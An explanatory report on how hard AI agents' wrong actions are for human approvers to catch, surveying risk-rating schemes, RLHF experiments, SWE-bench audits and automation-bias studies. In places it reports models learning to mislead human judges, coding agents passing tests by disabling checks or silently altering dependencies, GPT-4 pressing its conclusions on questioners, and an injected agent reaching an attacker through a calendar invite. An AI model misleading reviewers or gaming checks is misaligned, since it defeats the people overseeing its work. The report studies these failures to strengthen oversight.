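Inherent risk is the chance that a misstatement arises, control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to stop it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it. The auditor decides how much audit risk is acceptable, assesses inherent and control risk, and works out how low detection risk has to be. A lower detection risk requires more testing or better tests.

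A firm could plan its approvals the same way. Suppose an agent gets 2% of payments wrong, accounting software fails to stop half of those, and the firm will accept one wrong payment in 1,000. The bookkeeper who approves the payments can then miss at most 10% of the remaining errors. If a test with planted errors shows that the bookkeeper misses 90%, an approval prompt is not enough. Auditing standards also treat fraud as harder to detect than honest mistakes because people try to hide it, so a firm should set separate targets for accidents and attacks.

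### The NIST Phish Scale

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a scale that rates only how hard a phishing email is for people to spot. Phishing emails pose as legitimate messages to get people to click a harmful link or hand over a password. Many organizations send harmless imitations to their own staff and count the clicks, but a low click rate may mean only that the email was easy to recognize. *A Phish Scale* (Steves, Greene and Theofanos, 2019) proposed the rating, and *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) sets out the full procedure.

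The rater begins by counting cues, the features of the email that might reveal it as phishing or draw the reader in. The guide lists 23 kinds, including spelling mistakes, a link that hides its real address, a missing logo, threats, and a sender who poses as a colleague or boss. Each instance counts separately, so five spelling mistakes are five cues. More cues make an email easier to recognize, because the reader has more chances to become suspicious.

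The rater then judges how well the email's story fits the recipients' work. Five elements each get an even score from 0 to 8:

- how closely the email imitates a workplace process
- how relevant it is to the recipients' jobs
- how well it matches current events, inside or outside the organization
- how worried recipients would be about the consequences of not clicking
- how much training or warning recipients have had about such emails

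The rater adds the first four scores and subtracts the fifth. A total of 18 or more is a strong fit, 11 to 17 is medium, and 10 or less is weak. A table then gives the difficulty:

| Number of cues | Strong fit | Medium fit | Weak fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| 9–14 | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
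| 15 or more | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

Suppose a fake email tells the firm's bookkeeper that Marlow Paper has changed its bank account. A rater might score it 8, 8, 2 and 4 on the first four elements, then subtract 4 for training, for a total of 18. The email would be very difficult to detect if it had only five cues. If the same email went to the firm's delivery drivers, the first two scores might fall to 2 and 0, which would reduce the total to 4 and make the email only moderately difficult to detect.

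Steves and colleagues compared the ratings with click rates in seven exercises at NIST. The three emails rated very difficult had click rates between 20.5% and 49.3%. The four with lower ratings had rates between 8.7% and 11.6%.

This is a clear gap, but it is weak evidence for the scale as a whole. The researchers used the same click rates to set the boundaries between few, some and many cues, so the exercises were not an independent test. Fit with the recipients' work alone would also have separated the two groups, because all three very difficult emails had a strong fit and none of the others did. An email about unauthorized web browsing had 14 cues, and more than 40% of recipients clicked, while one about a compromised security token had 12 cues, and 8.7% clicked.

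The very difficult emails went to groups of 64 to 73 people who handled finance and administration. Groups doing the same kind of work clicked much less often on two moderately difficult emails (9.1% and 11.6%), so the recipients' jobs alone probably don't explain the gap.

A person who clicks may also become suspicious afterward, so a click is not quite the same as a miss. The security-token email led to a page that asked for login details, and only 24.4% of those who clicked entered any, which was 2.1% of everyone who received the email. Steves and colleagues think the password request probably made people suspicious. An approval prompt may be the last thing a person sees before the action runs, with no later page to arouse suspicion.

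The scale could be adapted to approval prompts. The cues might include an unfamiliar payee or an odd amount, and fit would mean how closely the action matches what the user asked for. However, agents often make mistakes during tasks the user requested, so a large share of their wrong actions would fit the request closely. A useful version would need finer distinctions, such as whether the screen shows anything to check the account number against.

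### Ratings for agents' actions

Some ratings for AI agents measure only what the action does. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades attacks on agents from L0 (no harm) to L6. An attempt that a control blocks is L1. A completed action that affects only the user is L2 if it is reversible and L3 if it is irreversible. One that reaches other people or shared data is L4, and one that expands someone's access is L5. L6 is a chain of increasingly severe harmful actions.

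In one test of this scale, a defense removed the agent's email tool, and the measured rate of successful attacks fell from 40% to zero. But in one run the agent reached the attacker by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event, which the test missed because its success check counted only emails. On Owiredu-Ashley's scale the invitation scored L4, the same as an email would have. That is reasonable as a measure of harm, but a reviewer might find a calendar invitation much less suspicious than an email to a stranger, and the scale doesn't record that difference.

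Three AI models that graded the same logs usually agreed with the scale's automatic scoring, but they rated every L6 chain as L4, because they identified the worst single action and missed the escalation. These chains resemble cumulative violations, and they show that even a severity rating can be wrong when harm is spread over several steps.

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, adapted FMEA but replaced detection with exposure, meaning how much of the system a failure affects and for how long. They took their four severity levels from MIL-STD-882E. In a simulated audit task, their rules sent 243 critical findings to people and 10,210 marginal ones to automated tracking.

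Leaving out detection makes some sense here, because the monitoring software ranked only what it had already detected. But the researchers had also planted errors in the documents, and the monitors could not distinguish those runs from clean ones. Boston and colleagues attribute this to faults in how the system's parts fitted together, which hid the signs of smaller errors. An error that no monitor flags never gets a severity level, and no person is asked to look at it.

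Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, rate 12 examples of agent failure by the scope of the harm, whether it is reversible, how independently the agent was acting, and how detectable the failure is before it does harm. They rate fabricated citations in a medical report as critical, and deleting active files because their names contain "old" as high. These ratings are their own illustrations, and they give only an overall rating for each example, so a reader can't tell whether the citations rate higher because they are harder to spot or because medical errors do more harm.

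*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) separates how serious a risk is from how hard it is to recognize. Its scenarios test whether agents notice risks, and they vary six factors that affect seriousness: the harm itself, how many people or files it touches, how vulnerable they are, what else depends on them, whether anyone can stop the action, and whether anyone can undo it. The scenarios separately vary five factors that make a risk harder to recognize, such as disguising a harmful instruction or hiding it among harmless tasks.

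However, the rating considers how difficult detection is for the agent, not for the reviewer. Shang and colleagues count a required confirmation prompt as full oversight, whatever the prompt shows. Asking the bookkeeper "Pay $4,800 to Marlow Paper?" would therefore count as full oversight of the altered invoice. Two of the difficulty factors could easily apply to reviewers too, since they may also overlook a disguised instruction or one bad payment in a long batch.

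Ghanem's verifiability criterion rates the quality of the available check. If the check is another AI model, someone must measure whether it tends to miss the same errors. A program that follows fixed rules scores better if it covers the kind of error in question. The framework also considers how quickly someone must decide and whether an attacker could influence what the agent reads.

The altered invoice would do badly on these criteria. The payment file is not an independent record, because the agent wrote it, and anyone who can email an invoice can influence the agent. Under Ghanem's rules, an agent can only advise when an action is hard to verify and has either high exposure to attackers or severe consequences, so the bookkeeper would have to make the payment. Ghanem would also test human reviewers with planted faults to see whether review is working, but the results would not change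 an action's verifiability score.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, sorts actions into 12 classes, mainly by how reversible they are, from reading data to moving money and creating other agents. A wire transfer belongs to the same class whether its account number is right, obviously wrong or subtly wrong. A separate rating describes the agent's autonomy. To qualify for the level at which a person approves every material action, a firm needs logs showing that its reviewers take time, sometimes edit what the agent proposes and sometimes refuse it. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, the agent gets a higher autonomy level, regardless of its settings.

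This is a useful safeguard against assuming that every approved action has been checked. But attentive reviewers can still miss errors, and logs of their attention won't reveal this. A bookkeeper who studies the altered invoice for two minutes and then approves it looks conscientious in the log. Hsu and colleagues also suggest planting wrong but harmless actions to measure how many of them reviewers catch. This would reveal the problem if some of the planted errors were as convincing as the altered invoice.

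### What laws and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, much as Guide 51 does. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems to be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. The people overseeing a system must be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance while monitoring it, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.

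Article 14 therefore requires that people be able to detect the system's errors, but it doesn't set the share they must catch or require anyone to rate how convincing the errors are. Its most specific rule covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Except in some police and border uses, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A false match is a plausible error because the system has picked out someone who looks like the right person. The second check will help less if both people compare the same two misleading photographs.

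Paying a supplier is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 probably wouldn't cover the bookkeeper's agent. Federal guidance for US banks has a similar gap. According to Hsu and colleagues, the model risk guidance that banking regulators issued in April 2026 excludes AI agents.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, tells organizations to consider factors such as an agent's access to sensitive data and the reversibility of its actions when they assess risk. It also tells them to require human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions. It warns about automation bias, but treats it as a problem with human oversight, separate from the rating of the action.

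### Convincing errors and available checks

The schemes differ in what a high or low rating reveals about detection:

| What the rating reflects | Schemes |
|---|---|
| How convincing a particular deception is to particular people | NIST Phish Scale |
| How likely people or controls are to catch a particular failure | FMEA's detection score, action priority, ISO 26262, the audit risk model |
| Whether a check or a chance to intervene exists | MIL-STD-882E for software, AURA-Eval's oversight factor |
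| Whether the check is independent of the agent | Ghanem's verifiability |
| Whether reviewers are really reviewing | Hsu and colleagues' autonomy level |
| Detectability, mixed with other factors | Syed and colleagues |
| Nothing about detection | MIL-STD-882E for other hazards, Owiredu-Ashley, Boston and colleagues |

None of these ratings for agents separately scores how convincing a wrong action would be to the person who has to approve it. Ghanem's comes closest, because a firm that asks whether its check is independent would discover that the payment file can't expose the altered invoice. But Ghanem's rating still wouldn't distinguish the payment to D. Kessler from the one with two swapped digits, because the same independent record could expose both.

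## How AI systems come to produce convincing errors

The way developers train an agent's underlying model partly determines how convincing the agent's errors are. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. Because collecting ratings is slow, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings, and use its scores instead.

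Raters can penalize only the errors they notice. If they approve a wrong answer, training makes similar answers more likely, just as it would for a right one. Training therefore tends to remove the errors raters catch and to keep, or even add, the ones they miss.

The effect on the people who rely on the model depends on what replaces the errors that raters caught. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers in every 1,000. Eighty are glaring, and raters miss 10% of those. Twenty are subtle, and raters miss 90% of those. Training then eliminates every error that raters caught:

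| | Wrong answers | Share that raters miss | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 26% | 26 |
| After training, if correct answers replace the caught errors | 26 | 65% | 17 |
| After training, if subtle errors replace the caught errors | 100 | 84% | 84 |

When a model learns to answer correctly, raters approve fewer errors in total, even though the remaining ones are harder to notice. A model that learns only to sound correct gets much higher ratings but is wrong as often as before.

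### An experiment on approval and accuracy

Mitchell and colleagues described this feedback loop as a risk. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried to measure it in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using models that were small even by 2024 standards.

In the question-answering task, a version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models. One predicted people's ratings of such arguments, and the other predicted preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. In the programming task, a version of DeepSeek-Coder earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

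For each task, people then judged outputs for 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which model had produced them. For question answering, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on test cases they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

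| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Judgments that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The figures for accepted wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. A lack of effort can't explain it either, because the readers used their full three minutes for both models and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

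The judges' comments suggest why the errors became more convincing. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterward, it argued more consistently and invented evidence that looked more relevant. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but had fewer of the mistakes people check for first. Its wrong programs could pass every test a judge wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first one.

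When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for actually being correct, its accuracy rose and it misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

### What the criticism changes

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training setup had made it almost impossible for the model to succeed honestly. The software cut passages to about a tenth of their average length before the model received them. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to determine the right answer. The reward model never received the passage, so it could score an argument only by how good it sounded.

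Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena training with full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model again, keeping the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing information therefore explains why the model learned so little, but perhaps not why accuracy fell in the original experiment.

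They did not repeat the human judgments or retrain models in the other two setups. They found milder problems in the programming task, where the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They said they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect there. They also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

In a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues replied that cutting off long inputs is common in training software. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack time to check a long document.

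The original human results still show that training can make wrong answers more convincing, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF does this, or does it to the same extent in current models. The criticized setup does resemble some approval prompts, because a reward model without the passage is in much the same position as a bookkeeper without the supplier's email. If a developer trained an agent on approvals from people who could not check its work, correct work would earn little more reward than work that only looked correct.

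### Patches that pass their tests

Researchers can study larger samples in software because they can check an agent's code by running it. Many use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported to open-source projects. An agent writes a patch (a change to the code), and the problem counts as solved if the patch passes selected tests from the project.

In automated program repair, a plausible patch is one that passes the available tests. It can still be wrong in ways the tests don't cover. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a bug in a mathematics library that wrongly reported imaginary coordinates under a particular setting. The agent's patch turned off the check for imaginary coordinates under that setting. The false error disappeared and the tests passed, but the library would now accept coordinates that really were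 imaginary.

A person might still reject a patch like this after it passes a set of tests. But a reviewer who sees that all the tests passed has lost one of the main reasons to look closer.

Wang, Pradel and Liu compared passing patches from three coding agents with the fixes human developers had written. New tests showed that 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the human fix. Not every difference is an error, so the researchers inspected a sample and estimate that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong.

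A more aggressive audit, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found more errors. It used a language model to write patches that were wrong but passed the existing tests, and then to write new tests to expose them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (about 20%) from 30 leading agents, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one case, 25 patches failed to convert a database password to text. They had passed because the original test used only a password that was already text.

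Human reviewers reject even more patches, but not always because the code is wrong. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written patches. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after the figure is adjusted for how often they rejected human-written patches that the projects had accepted. Many of their objections concerned code quality, so the rejection rate does not measure how often the code was wrong.

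Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Some of those tasks have tests that reject correct patches, while others let incomplete patches pass. Tests that covered too little were the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to an AI-assisted review, and in 9.4% according to human engineers.

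In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, 34 of them because of insufficient tests. They also found that some agents had altered stored copies of other software the project relied on. Even a careful reader of the patch would have missed these changes because they did not appear in it.

### Answers to a challenge

A reviewer who doubts an agent's work can question the agent, but the reply may make the error more convincing. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study by Randazzo and colleagues of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

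When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics and analysis to support it. If they persisted, the replies added apologies, flattery and assurances of transparency but kept the same conclusion. GPT-4 answered further questions with a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the replies could include large amounts of unrequested data.

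*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, and the smaller figure may cover only those who challenged GPT-4's answers. Counting tactics does not show how often they led consultants to accept a wrong recommendation. A model should defend its answer when the answer is right. GPT-4 is several generations old, so newer models may respond differently.

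Still, the study is a reason not to treat an agent's explanation as an independent check. If the bookkeeper asks whether the account number for Marlow Paper is correct, the agent may reply that it matches the payment file, which is true but doesn't show that the number is correct. The bookkeeper could settle the question by checking the supplier's original email.

### Fewer errors and less visible errors

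Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a common worry that even if AI tools are making fewer errors, the remaining ones sound convincing enough that users miss them. Coding agents are making fewer errors on benchmarks. Dan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in the cleaned version of SWE-Bench Pro.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that the remaining errors are less visible. Li asked three AI judges to assess patches from 35 versions of a simple coding agent without showing them the test results. The versions solved between 20.0% and 77.6% of the problems. Among failed patches for the same problem, the judges accepted those from the more capable half of the versions 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the less capable half. Li found the same pattern in eight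 versions of another agent.

These judges were AI models, and people may react differently. Some of the "failed" patches may also have been correct. Dan and colleagues point out that as agents improve, more of their remaining failures come from faulty tasks, and a judge who accepts a correct patch has not missed an error. Faulty tasks probably don't explain the whole pattern, since METR's maintainers found only one problem out of 27 where the tests had rejected valid patches, but they were reviewing patches from older agents.

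The difficulty of the problem also matters. Li's judges accepted failed patches much more often on problems that few other agents had solved. As with the blurred invoices described earlier, errors on these problems are both more common and harder to catch. Among agents that operate websites, however, failures were accepted less often on harder tasks.

Other results do not fit a simple link between capability and convincing errors. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified. He counted a problem as a silent failure if the model submitted a patch in all five runs and every patch failed the tests.

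| Model | Runs that solved the problem | Problems with silent failure | Share of failed runs from those problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 33 | 80% |

The weakest model did worst on both counts. Gemini solved fewer problems than Claude, but more of its failures were visible because it often submitted nothing. Whether a model gives up when stuck may therefore matter as much as its capability. Mehta also found that a model's wrong patches for the same problem tended to resemble one another, so a reviewer who reran the agent and got a similar patch could easily mistake the agreement for confirmation.

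Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but METR's maintainers also found more cases in which a passing patch did not properly fix the problem. The next two Claude models improved mainly by making less serious errors and writing better code. The gap between passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers seemed to widen over time, but the trend was weak and was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best available at release.

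Even if stronger agents' errors are harder to see, fewer of them may get through. In Li's data, the weakest agent failed 80 of every 100 problems and the strongest failed about 22. If a judge missed 35% of the weakest agent's errors and 70% of the strongest agent's, 28 wrong patches would get through from the weakest agent and about 16 from the strongest. But one judge's miss rates ranged from 7.5% to 95% across the agents. If those extremes belonged to the weakest and strongest agents, 6 wrong patches would get through from the weakest and 21 from the strongest.

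A firm that upgrades its agent would therefore have to measure again how often its reviewers miss errors. When Li corrected the judges' scores for a new version of an agent using their error rates on the old one, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

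## Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists measured how often people miss an automated system's errors long before anyone built AI agents. In a typical experiment, participants do a task with an automated aid that is usually right, and researchers record how they respond when it is wrong. The tasks differ from answering an approval prompt, but both require people to notice occasional mistakes by a system they have reason to trust.

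### A simulated flight

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which 80 students flew a basic flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, a task that needed constant attention. They also had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. For half of the students, an automated aid announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

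Each student faced 100 events, according to Skitka's report to NASA. The aid failed to announce six of them, so students could make up to six omission errors. On another six, its recommendation contradicted the gauges or map, so they could also make up to six commission errors.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that students with the aid missed about 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed about 65% of the wrong recommendations, and only one of these students followed none.

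Even so, the aid improved students' overall scores. On the 88 events for which it gave correct advice, aided students responded correctly to 83 on average and unaided students to 72. On the 12 events for which it failed, the reported averages imply that aided students responded correctly to fewer than 6 and unaided students to nearly 12. The aid therefore led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events and about 6 fewer on the other 12. If a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on any other event, the aid would have caused more harm than it prevented.

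The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. It was right 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in recommending responses, but on average they estimated about 82% for each. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. A bookkeeper could similarly believe that the firm's agent makes many mistakes and still not check the payment on the screen.

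### Training, expertise and accountability

Skitka then tested possible remedies on 144 students, who all had the aid and worked either alone or in pairs. For half, the word "Verify" appeared with every recommendation. The training also taught each student one of three things: that they could check the aid's recommendations, that they must check them, or that people tend to make omission and commission errors and can take steps to avoid them.

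Only the training about these errors helped. Students who received it still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations (43%), compared with 3.84 among those who had learned only that they could check. The "Verify" label and the second crew member made no significant difference, and nothing reduced omission errors.

In their 2010 review of the research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. They attributed much of the bias to how people divide their attention, since people with several things to do tend to neglect the one that a machine seems to be handling.

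Accountability has shown more promise, but its effect depends on what people are accountable for. In one experiment in the review, people made fewer errors when they had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Holding them accountable for other parts of the task did not have the same benefit. A firm that judges its bookkeeper by how quickly payments go out should therefore not expect this accountability to make the bookkeeper check more carefully.

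Aviation Today describes an example of experts making a commission error. Professional pilots were flying a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco when a cockpit display showed a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterward, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

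### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The effect of experience on errors is easier to see in medical imaging, because researchers can show the same images to junior and senior doctors. In the mammogram experiment described earlier (*Automation Bias in Mammography*), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave radiologists a suggested rating for each image. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

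In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists check 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. The radiologists read each scan once with commercial AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half the scans, the software had marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there.

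The table gives the results by experience. Its last two columns show how often the radiologists were certain that a falsely marked place contained no aneurysm.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion right | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion wrong | Certain of no aneurysm, without AI | Certain of no aneurysm, with false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
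| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the mammogram suggestions were right, so experience made a noticeable difference only when the suggestions were wrong. A hospital therefore could not have used ordinary results to identify which of its radiologists would resist a bad suggestion. A firm would have the same difficulty with its reviewers if its agent was usually right.

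The mammogram figures compare readers' scores with right and wrong suggestions but include no unaided baseline, so some of the difference may come from right suggestions raising the scores. Kim and colleagues measured the AI's effect more directly, because the same people looked at the same places with and without it. However, their study included only three radiologists at each level of experience, and the drop among the moderately experienced was not statistically significant.

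The false findings in the brain scans were plausible because they marked normal features that can resemble an aneurysm, such as a looped vessel or a slight widening where a branch begins. Inexperienced readers recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of 30 false findings, compared with 9 of 30 when they saw the same places without the AI. Two radiologists said that possible legal consequences would make them feel obliged to follow up a finding they doubted. People sometimes go along with a system even when they think it is probably wrong.

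The very experienced radiologists resisted the false aneurysm marks but not the wrong mammogram ratings. The form of the advice may be one reason, though neither experiment tested this. A mark on an artery shows the reader exactly where to look, so an expert can recognize a normal loop. A suggested rating for a whole mammogram gives the reader less to check.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight on average. The predictions did not improve their performance, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent evidence, even though the two overlapped. The bookkeeper would make the same mistake with the altered invoice by counting the agent's assurance and the payment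 file as two independent sources.

### Why people miss rare targets

People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

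When tools were rarer, people missed a larger share of them but fewer in total. At miss rates of 16% and 30%, they would miss 16 tools in 1,000 pictures if 100 were present, and 3 if 10 were present. If the miss rate had stayed at 16%, they would have missed only 1.6 of the 10.

Judging by the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues described earlier, the cause is mainly a stricter threshold, not lower sensitivity. People could still tell a tool from a hair dryer, but they needed more evidence before reporting a tool. This effect differs from the decline in attention over many approval prompts because a target can be rare from the first picture.

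An automated check could change how often errors appear among the actions a person reviews. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that radiologists would unconsciously change how readily they flag abnormalities if AI sorted mammograms so that one reading list contained more cancers than usual. Similarly, software that approves routine payments and sends the bookkeeper only suspicious ones might make the bookkeeper quicker to refuse. This would help with errors that look at least slightly odd, but it would do little for the altered invoice, which the software might approve without sending it to the bookkeeper.

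The miss rates in this section may not hold for agents whose errors are rare. The aid in the flight task failed on 12% of events, and 30% of the mammogram suggestions after the first 10 were wrong. A useful payment agent would be wrong much less often. If people respond to rare agent errors as they do to rare tools in luggage, they would miss a larger share of those errors than these experiments suggest.

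### Teachers and harsh grades

In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether people correct the same mistake less often when they think an AI made it. They asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review one student's answers and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and others that an AI system had.

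The grade was always a 5, which was wrong by three points. The student deserved an 8 in the harsh version, with four of five answers correct, and a 2 in the lenient version, with only one correct. The teachers saw a list of which answers were correct and then gave their own grade. The researchers measured how far that grade was from the deserved one.

| Proposed grade | Average distance from deserved grade, colleague | Average distance from deserved grade, AI |
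|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

For harsh grades, teachers left more of the error in place when they believed the grade came from an AI. The averages differ by about 14%. After adjusting for differences such as the teachers' subjects and counties, Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. For lenient grades, the AI label made no statistically significant difference.

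When the proposed grade was too lenient, whoever had supposedly proposed it, teachers remained nearly two points away from the deserved grade on average. The estimate of the label's effect on lenient grades is imprecise, and on its own it can't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. However, an analysis that combined both versions found that the label's effect differed significantly between them.

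It is less clear why the AI label mattered. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing a harsh AI as competent. But teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's for both harsh and lenient grades, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after grading, so the ratings might reflect the grades they had just given.

The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some differences between groups are uncertain, but the results give no evidence that people who are comfortable with technology are safer reviewers.

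The teachers had five answers, each marked right or wrong, which was almost everything they needed to find the right grade, but many still didn't find it. Showing the decisive fact in an approval prompt may therefore not be enough, even when using it takes only simple arithmetic.

### Help that works when the AI is right

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked whether people and AI together can outperform either alone. They collected 1,886 questions that tested knowledge, fact-checking, reading long texts and detecting deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online answered them.

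On a test set that excluded the easiest collection of questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of people working without the AI's help was right 49.9% of the time. The AI was wrong and the majority vote was right on only 8.9% of all questions. Since the AI was wrong on about 31%, the majority vote was right on fewer than a third of the questions the AI got wrong.

The researchers then selected questions on which the AI was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where it was wrong.

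Xu and colleagues interpret this difference as overreliance, but some of it would appear even if everyone checked carefully, because people have to find the answer themselves unless the suggestion is right. Their accuracy on these questions also had little room to fall, because most of their unaided answers were already wrong. The researchers' review of individual responses is stronger evidence of overreliance. On tedious questions, people used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut, and they favored the AI's first suggestion even when the second was correct.

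On the deception questions, the AI's confidence predicted whether its answer was right no better than chance, so an agent's confidence may be a poor guide to which actions a firm should show a reviewer. The researchers also broke questions into smaller parts and gave people the parts on which the AI was unsure. This helped with some reading and research questions but not with detecting deception. In conversations about gardening, for instance, the parts concerned the gardening advice, and nobody was asked whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. A reviewer who approves an agent's steps one at a time could miss a violation that the steps add up to for the same reason.

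People can also respond to an AI tool's errors by using it less. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at drawing ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

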